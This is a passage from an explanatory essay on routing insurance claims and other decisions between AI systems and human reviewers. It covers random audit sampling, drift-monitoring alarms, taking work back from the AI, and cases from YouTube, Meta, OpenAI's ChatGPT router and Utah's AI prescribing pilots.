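Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyzed an extreme form of this loop in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their model, an officer visits one of two areas each day. Software picks the area at random, with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded there, and adds any crime the officer finds to the record. If visits turn up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the software eventually sends the officer to the second area every time. Reports from residents weaken the effect but don't remove it. An insurer would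 risk the same result if it focused its reviews on the kinds of claim with the most recorded errors.

The insurer's own figures may not reveal the problem. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) simulates a lender that learns only from the loans it grants. Its first training data included no good borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants, so the model refused the whole group, and repeated retraining didn't correct this. The model ranked a good borrower above a bad one about 81% of the time on the lender's own data, but only 66% of the time on an unbiased sample. For a lender that started with representative data, the figures were about 80% and 76%, so the worse model looked slightly better when each was judged on its own lender's data.

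The remedy is to send some randomly chosen cases to whoever would not normally get them, which is called random exploration. The insurer's audit sampling already does this for claims that the AI settles. At a sampling rate of 5%, people check about ten of the 200 claims scored at 0.92 each day. After 20 days, they will have found about 30 mistakes in 200 checks, compared with the 16 expected at a score of 0.92. A router trained on those checks can learn that the new scores are too high.

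A router also needs to explore by sending people some cases it would normally leave with the AI. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers to someone can't detect when that person recovers. The insurer's router leaves the hardest 100 claims with the AI because adjusters are right on only 55% of them. If adjusters got moisture meters and improved to 75%, reviewing those claims would save $2,000 a day, but the router would have no reviews from which to detect the improvement. Sending adjusters five of these claims a day would cost about $100 a day while their accuracy stayed at 55%.

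Not every router needs to explore. According to *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), a router must explore some of the time if it learns only how its own choice turned out. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) shows that a router can do without exploration if it always sees the true outcome and that outcome reveals which expert would have done better. This is the case when forecasting tomorrow's temperature, but not when an insurer never reopens its claims.

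The router must not determine which of its decisions are checked. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) argues that when a model decides which actions an AI may carry out, the audit rate has to be independent of the model's scores. Exploration can harm people in some settings. Chien and colleagues note that a borrower who gets a loan at random may end up with worse credit, whereas an extra check on an insurance claim mostly costs the insurer $10.

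*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system Pinterest built to address these problems. An AI lets some posts through and sends the rest to reviewers, who also check a sample of the posts it let through. The software records each post's chance of being checked and weights the results accordingly, so a mistake found in a 5% sample counts as 20. Before a retrained model can replace the old one, it has to do well on the following month's posts and then run in the background without acting on any. In tests on six months of past data, the AI let through the half of the posts with the lowest risk scores. It missed 17.7% of the low-quality posts after retraining on a representative random selection, and 13.3% after retraining on a controlled mixture of typical, uncertain and recent posts.

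### Which designs make drift visible

People can see when a fixed rule has become outdated. If the threshold is still 0.90 but the review share has dropped from 30% to 10%, the claims, the scores or the queue must have changed. Anyone can inspect the rule and ask whether 0.90 is still right, but years may pass before anyone does, and the rule won't correct itself. In the example, the insurer would keep losing $3,600 a day until somebody changed the threshold.

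A retrained router might stop that loss without help if it learns from random checks. It might also move 200 claims a day from adjusters to the AI because of a flaw in its training data, without any manager deciding on it. The review share alone won't show whether the claims or the router changed. To find out, the managers can run the old and new routers on the same month of claims. This is much easier if the router retrains on fixed dates than if it learns continuously, because the managers then have a definite old version to compare.

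A supervisor who approves each allocation may notice that claims are going to different places than they used to. But her approval rate is a poor way to detect drift, because a supervisor who has stopped reading the proposals will also approve nearly everything. The insurer could instead occasionally insert a clearly wrong proposal and count how many of these she rejects, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It should tell supervisors about these tests and make sure the test proposals can't take effect.

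### A monitoring routine

These alarm levels suit the insurer's original threshold rule, with 1,000 claims a day and 300 reviews.

| Measure | How often | Normal result | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that adjusters review | Daily | 30% | Below 25% or above 35% |
| Share of claims that reach the AI and get a score | Daily | Nearly 100% | Below 99% |
| AI mistakes in 700 random checks | Every 20 working days | 14 | 22 or more |
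| Disagreements when a second adjuster decides 200 middle-group claims | Every 20 working days | 4 | 10 or more |
| Days on which the storm rule allocates claims | Weekly | None without a storm | 3 in a row without a storm |
| Wrong test proposals that the supervisor rejects, if she approves allocations | 20 a month | Nearly all | Fewer than 15 |
| Past claims that would change hands | Before each update or retraining | Very few | More than 1% |

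Managers will start to ignore an alarm that goes off every week. Chance alone moves the daily review share by about three points in either direction, and seasons will move it further, so managers should adjust the first alarm to their own records. If the AI's error rate stays at 2%, the alarm for its mistakes will go off by chance about once every three years. The alarm for disagreements goes off early enough for managers to act before reviews become a waste of money. If two adjusters make mistakes independently, they will disagree on about 4 of 200 claims when each is right 99% of the time, and on about 19 when each is right 95% of the time.

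The update that raised the middle group's scores would set off the first alarm on its first day. The random checks would take about ten working days to find 22 mistakes. They are still necessary because the AI can become less accurate without its scores changing, and then the review share stays at 30%.

An alarm shows that something has changed, but often not what. To find the cause, the insurer can keep a reference set of perhaps 200 past claims whose right answers it has established. If the AI scores the same files differently, the AI or the software around it has changed. If the scores are the same, the managers should look at the incoming claims. They can test adjusters by mixing some of the old files in with the new ones. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an AI that grades conversations, in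 which one reference set, updated with cases from audits, is used to test both the human raters and new versions of the AI. The insurer's set needs new cases too, because adjusters will start to recognize the old files and a new kind of fraud won't appear in them.

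## Taking work back and changing the rule

Someone has to be able to act when an alarm goes off. Suppose the insurer's fraud investigator finds several forged plumbers' invoices, and the claims managers decide that, from next week, adjusters should handle every small water-damage claim that includes a plumber's invoice. About 150 of the 1,000 daily claims include one. Adjusters already review 40 of these, and the AI settles the other 110, which it scores at about 0.98.

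Any design can be tested the same way, by asking whether the rule owner could return a class of cases to people by next week. To do that, someone needs the authority to order the change without waiting for a vendor, and the system needs a setting that moves these claims and few others. The managers need a forecast of how many claims will move and what that will cost, enough adjusters who can still do the work, and a way to undo the change if the forgeries turn out to be rare.

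The managers can make the forecast with the prices from the first version of the claims example. If the AI's scores are still right, reviewing the 110 claims raises the cost of each from $4 to $20, adding $1,760 a day. If forgeries have pushed the AI's accuracy on these claims below 90%, the reviews save money. But the adjusters are already busy with 300 reviews a day, so the backlog would grow by 110 claims a day and reach 550 by the end of the first week. To make room, the managers could leave 110 middle-group claims a day with the AI, at an extra cost of $10 each. The whole precaution would then cost $2,860 a day if forgeries are rare.

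### Where each design gets stuck

A threshold is easy to change and change back, but it can't single out the invoice claims. To catch them, the managers would have to raise it above 0.98, which would send all 1,000 claims to adjusters.

With a list of exceptions, the managers need to add one line, provided that the software can recognize a plumber's invoice. If the claim form records only "attachment", somebody has to build that check first. The new line has to come before any exception that gives claims to the AI, such as the one for scores below 0.70. The managers can then run last month's claims through the new list and see exactly which ones would have been assigned differently.

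With an approval step, the change can start the same afternoon, because the managers only have to tell the supervisor. She then has to catch 110 claims a day among 1,000 proposals, and if she misses one in ten, the AI still settles 11 of them. It would be safer to change the AI's instructions so that it proposes an adjuster for these claims, and to check the log each evening for any the AI still settled.

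A learned router has no written rule to edit, and moving its cutoff wouldn't pick out the claims with invoices. Retraining requires examples, and the investigator has found only a few forgeries. The managers could switch the router off, but only if they have kept a rule for allocating claims without it.

| Design | Setting to change | Forecast | Way to undo it | Where it gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
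| Threshold | The number 0.90 | Replay old scores | Restore the number | Moves 700 claims to reach 110 |
| List of exceptions | One new line | Replay old claims | Delete the line | Too few adjusters |
| Approval step | The supervisor's or the AI's instructions | Rough estimate | Withdraw the instructions | The supervisor's attention |
| Learned router | The training data | Run the retrained router on old claims | Restore the old version | Too few known forgeries |

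The quickest way to fix the router is to put a written exception in front of it. Managers also have to lower the review capacity the router works with, or it will keep sending adjusters as many other claims as before. Even then, the router has the same limit as the list of exceptions, because somebody has to review the claims.

### When the reviewers are missing

YouTube had this problem in 2020, when its reviewers stayed home during the pandemic. Normally, software flags videos that may be harmful and people assess them, clearing millions each quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says the company could either limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would leave more harmful videos online, or let software remove videos that nobody had reviewed. It chose the second option. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted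 lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

The table combines removal totals from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, appeals from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and reinstatements from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*. The success rates are YouTube's own figures.

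| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Successful appeals | 25% | 50% |

Creators appealed about 2.7% of removals in the first quarter and 2.9% in the second. Since that share hardly changed while the success rate of appeals doubled, wrongful removals probably became more common. Nobody can calculate the true error rate from these figures, because most creators never appealed.

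YouTube also made the software's mistakes less harmful. It put extra resources into appeals, and when it removed a video without human review, it issued a strike, a penalty against the creator's account, only if it was very confident of a violation. When a storm forces the insurer to rely more on the AI, it could, for example, let the AI refuse a doubtful claim but allow only a person to mark the customer as a suspected fraudster.

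YouTube returned work to people gradually as reviewers came back, starting with the areas where they would have the most impact. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, later told the Financial Times that people were again vetting potentially harmful videos, according to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Removed Twice as Many Videos After Switch to AI Moderation*. In YouTube's more recent account of its process, software usually flags a video and a trained reviewer assesses it before the company acts. YouTube still had reviewers to bring back, but an insurer that had dismissed its adjusters after a similar switch would have to recruit and train new ones.

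### Thresholds that leave cases with nobody

Taking a decision away from software doesn't always give it to a person. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down. Meta would focus them on illegal and high-severity content and, for less serious violations, wait until someone reported a problem. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes him as saying that Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts.

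Suppose a filter removes every post that it scores at 0.80 or more, and Meta raises that threshold to 0.95. If 1,000 minor posts a day score between the two numbers and 880 of them break the rules, the change leaves 120 innocent posts and 880 bad ones online. Nobody decides these cases unless a user complains, so reviewers don't receive 1,000 new cases a day. The insurer, by contrast, has to pay or refuse every claim, so each claim it takes from the AI becomes work for an adjuster.

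Techdirt interpreted the announcement as a tacit admission that Meta's AI wasn't good enough for nuanced moderation. That may be true, but a company would also raise the threshold if it came to see wrongful removals as more harmful, even if its AI was as accurate as ever. Whoever changes a threshold should record the reason, because a better-calibrated AI would justify lowering it again if the scores had been unreliable, but not if the company had changed its mind about how harmful mistakes are.

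### Returning a choice to users

OpenAI partly reversed a routing decision within days. The case is only partly comparable to the insurer's, because ChatGPT's router chose between AI models and OpenAI didn't have to find human reviewers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe GPT-5, launched on August 7, 2025, as a single system that switched automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. Paying users could also select the reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, manually.

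The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the switching had broken for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In the same statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), he promised to adjust the router's decision boundary, show more clearly which model was answering, and make it easier to turn on reasoning by hand. On August 12, OpenAI added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and put the older GPT-4o back in the default menu for paying users. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* pointed out that users now had to choose for themselves when the router failed, and that the choice might be even more complicated than before.

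On December 11, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and those on its cheap Go plan. Free users got the quick model by default and could select Thinking themselves. This fixed rule with a manual exception replaced the router after about four months. OpenAI said it wanted to maximize choice, but it published no comparison of the answers people got before and after. The change is evidence that a company can remove a router quickly, but it doesn't show which arrangement worked better.

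OpenAI kept control of some allocations. In 2025 its router sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. On October 3, after improving GPT-5 Instant, OpenAI began sending those parts to GPT-5 Instant instead, even when the user had selected a different non-reasoning model. The insurer's managers also want to be able to reassign a whole class of cases, in their case claims with invoices, with one decision.

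An unintended change can last for weeks. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time for two of ChatGPT's settings and accidentally shortened it for a third. It restored the third on February 4, 25 days later. An insurer that edits one exception should run old claims of every kind through the edited rule, including those it didn't mean to reassign.

### A schedule for revisions in Utah

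An organization can also decide in advance when it will revise the division of labor. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after the AI makes them for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

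The number of patients can only rise, so it can't trigger a return to an earlier stage, but errors could. Bara's task matrix demotes an AI after a single critical error, and a prescribing pilot could reasonably do the same. But the weekly sample may be slow to reveal one. If a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and 1% contain a serious mistake, the sample will include one about every five weeks. Reports from patients and pharmacists should therefore also count.

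An update to the AI is another reason to take work back, because only the old version was tested on the first 100 patients. Even without an update, a good start is weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 prescriptions without an error, and 0.6% after 500.

Nolla's permission also expires 12 months after the AI becomes available to customers, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). If the law changes before then, the state can require an amendment, but the existing terms apply until the parties sign one. If they can't agree on one, the agreement ends when the new law takes effect or when they jointly conclude that no amendment is possible, whichever is later. The company therefore has some influence over when a change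 in the law ends its permission.

Authority was disputed in an earlier Utah pilot, which lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) dates its start to January 2026. In an April 20 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) strongly recommended suspending the pilot immediately and complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted a day later that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter.

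The board had medical expertise, but it could only recommend. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes these agreements with the agency that regulates the industry, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October the state approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). An insurer could avoid a similar dispute by letting its senior adjusters suspend an allocation for, say, two weeks while managers consider their objection.

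Accounts differ on whether Doctronic's schedule counts physician reviews overall or by class of drug, which matters for taking work back. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarizes an article by law and health policy professor Michelle Mello. It describes physicians reviewing the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. With one count for all 192 drugs, a rarely used drug could reach the last stage after only a few of its renewals had been checked. Separate counts would also make it natural to move one class of drug back to an earlier stage without moving the others.

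The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that schedules of this kind make human review episodic instead of continuous. Random checks partly address this objection, but they accumulate slowly. Physicians need 300 checks without an error to rule out an error rate above 1%, which takes 3,000 renewals if they check 10% of them.

### Limits around a router

The insurer can apply a short list of written limits before claims reach the router. Injury claims would always go to adjusters, and so would claims with plumbers' invoices until the managers knew more about the forgeries. If a retrained version of the router would route more than 1% of past claims differently, the insurer could also keep the old version in use until a manager approves the new one.

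An empty list costs almost nothing to maintain, but a limit in use has a cost that the managers can calculate. If the limit keeps 20 claims a day with adjusters, and the AI would have settled them as reliably as other easy claims, the limit costs $16 per claim, or $320 a day.

Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons for handling different classes of case differently. The first comes from contingency theory, which holds that no organizational structure is best everywhere. They suggest using fixed checks in stable conditions and having people step in as needed in uncertain ones. The second is that monitoring an AI closely on high-consequence tasks can cost so much that using a person is cheaper. The insurer should include that cost when it decides which claims to keep with adjusters permanently.

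The AI can help revise the limits. After a month of reviews, it might report that all the forged invoices came from three firms and propose narrowing the exception to those firms. Because this change would return claims to the AI, an adjuster should check a random sample of invoices from other firms before the managers approve it.

The exception should also expire, for example after 60 days, so that it doesn't outlast its purpose. If the managers forget about a limit that keeps claims with people, those claims go back to the AI when the limit expires. The end of a permission for the AI can instead return claims to people, much as Utah's relief from its usual rules ends unless the parties extend it. That is safer if the adjusters can absorb the work, but if a large permission expired the morning after a storm, hundreds of customers could be left waiting. The software should therefore warn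 the managers a month ahead and include a forecast of the extra reviews.

Finally, the insurer can always keep a share of ordinary claims with people. The random audit already gives adjusters 35 easy claims a day, which also keeps them in practice if they decide each one before seeing the AI's answer. Ten adjusters would each get about 70 of these claims every 20 working days. But each would see a frozen-pipe claim only about once every two weeks, so it would be better to give all of those to the same two people.

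### Authority without adjusters

Managers can have full authority over the rule and still be unable to use it, which is a serious objection to all these limits. If nobody is free to review the invoice claims, a new exception only moves them from the AI to a queue. If the remaining adjusters have forgotten how to assess the claims, the exception may replace good decisions with bad ones. Managers may also no longer know enough to see that the rule needs changing. YouTube described human review as necessary for training its systems and as a check on them, so a company that cuts its reviewers also loses evidence about its software.

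Taking work back can be hardest where AI was most useful. Stanford Health Policy lists a shortage of providers among the problems that Utah's renewal pilot addresses. If the state suspended the pilot, some patients would go back to waiting for a doctor.

A router could make the shortage worse. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing literature that links managing workers by software, in fields such as ride-hailing and logistics, to stress, health risks and worse jobs. Adjusters' work differs from drivers', but if a router sent adjusters only difficult claims all day, some might leave, and the insurer would have fewer people to take work back.

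The best reply is that a limit costs little enough to be worth having even if the insurer can use it only for small classes of claim. The insurer can also prepare for larger classes without paying people to wait. If an adjuster reviews 30 claims a day, taking back the 110 invoice claims requires four more adjusters. Keeping four permanently in reserve would cost $1,200 a day at the usual $10 a review, while a plan to give up 110 middle-group reviews costs $1,100 a day, and only on the days when the insurer uses it. The plan fails if the insurer has already cut so many adjusters that the rest handle only claims it can't leave with the AI.

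Both sides have some evidence, though none of it comes from a controlled test. YouTube changed its allocation because reviewers were missing and changed it back as they returned. This supports the objection, but it is one company's account of an unusual year. OpenAI's release notes support the part of the reply about settings, because the company restored manual choices in five days. They don't show that an organization can find skilled people as quickly. Anthropic's written rules for Claude Code are closer to the insurer's limits, but the user who has to approve an action is normally already at the keyboard.

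An insurer can get better evidence by rehearsing. Once or twice a year, the managers could take back all frozen-pipe claims for a working week, which would add 100 reviews and cost about $1,600. They would record how long the change took to reach the first claim, how much the queue grew, and how many of the adjusters' decisions a senior colleague judged right. If the adjusters got 85 of the 100 right instead of the usual 95, they would need training before the insurer could safely return that work to them.
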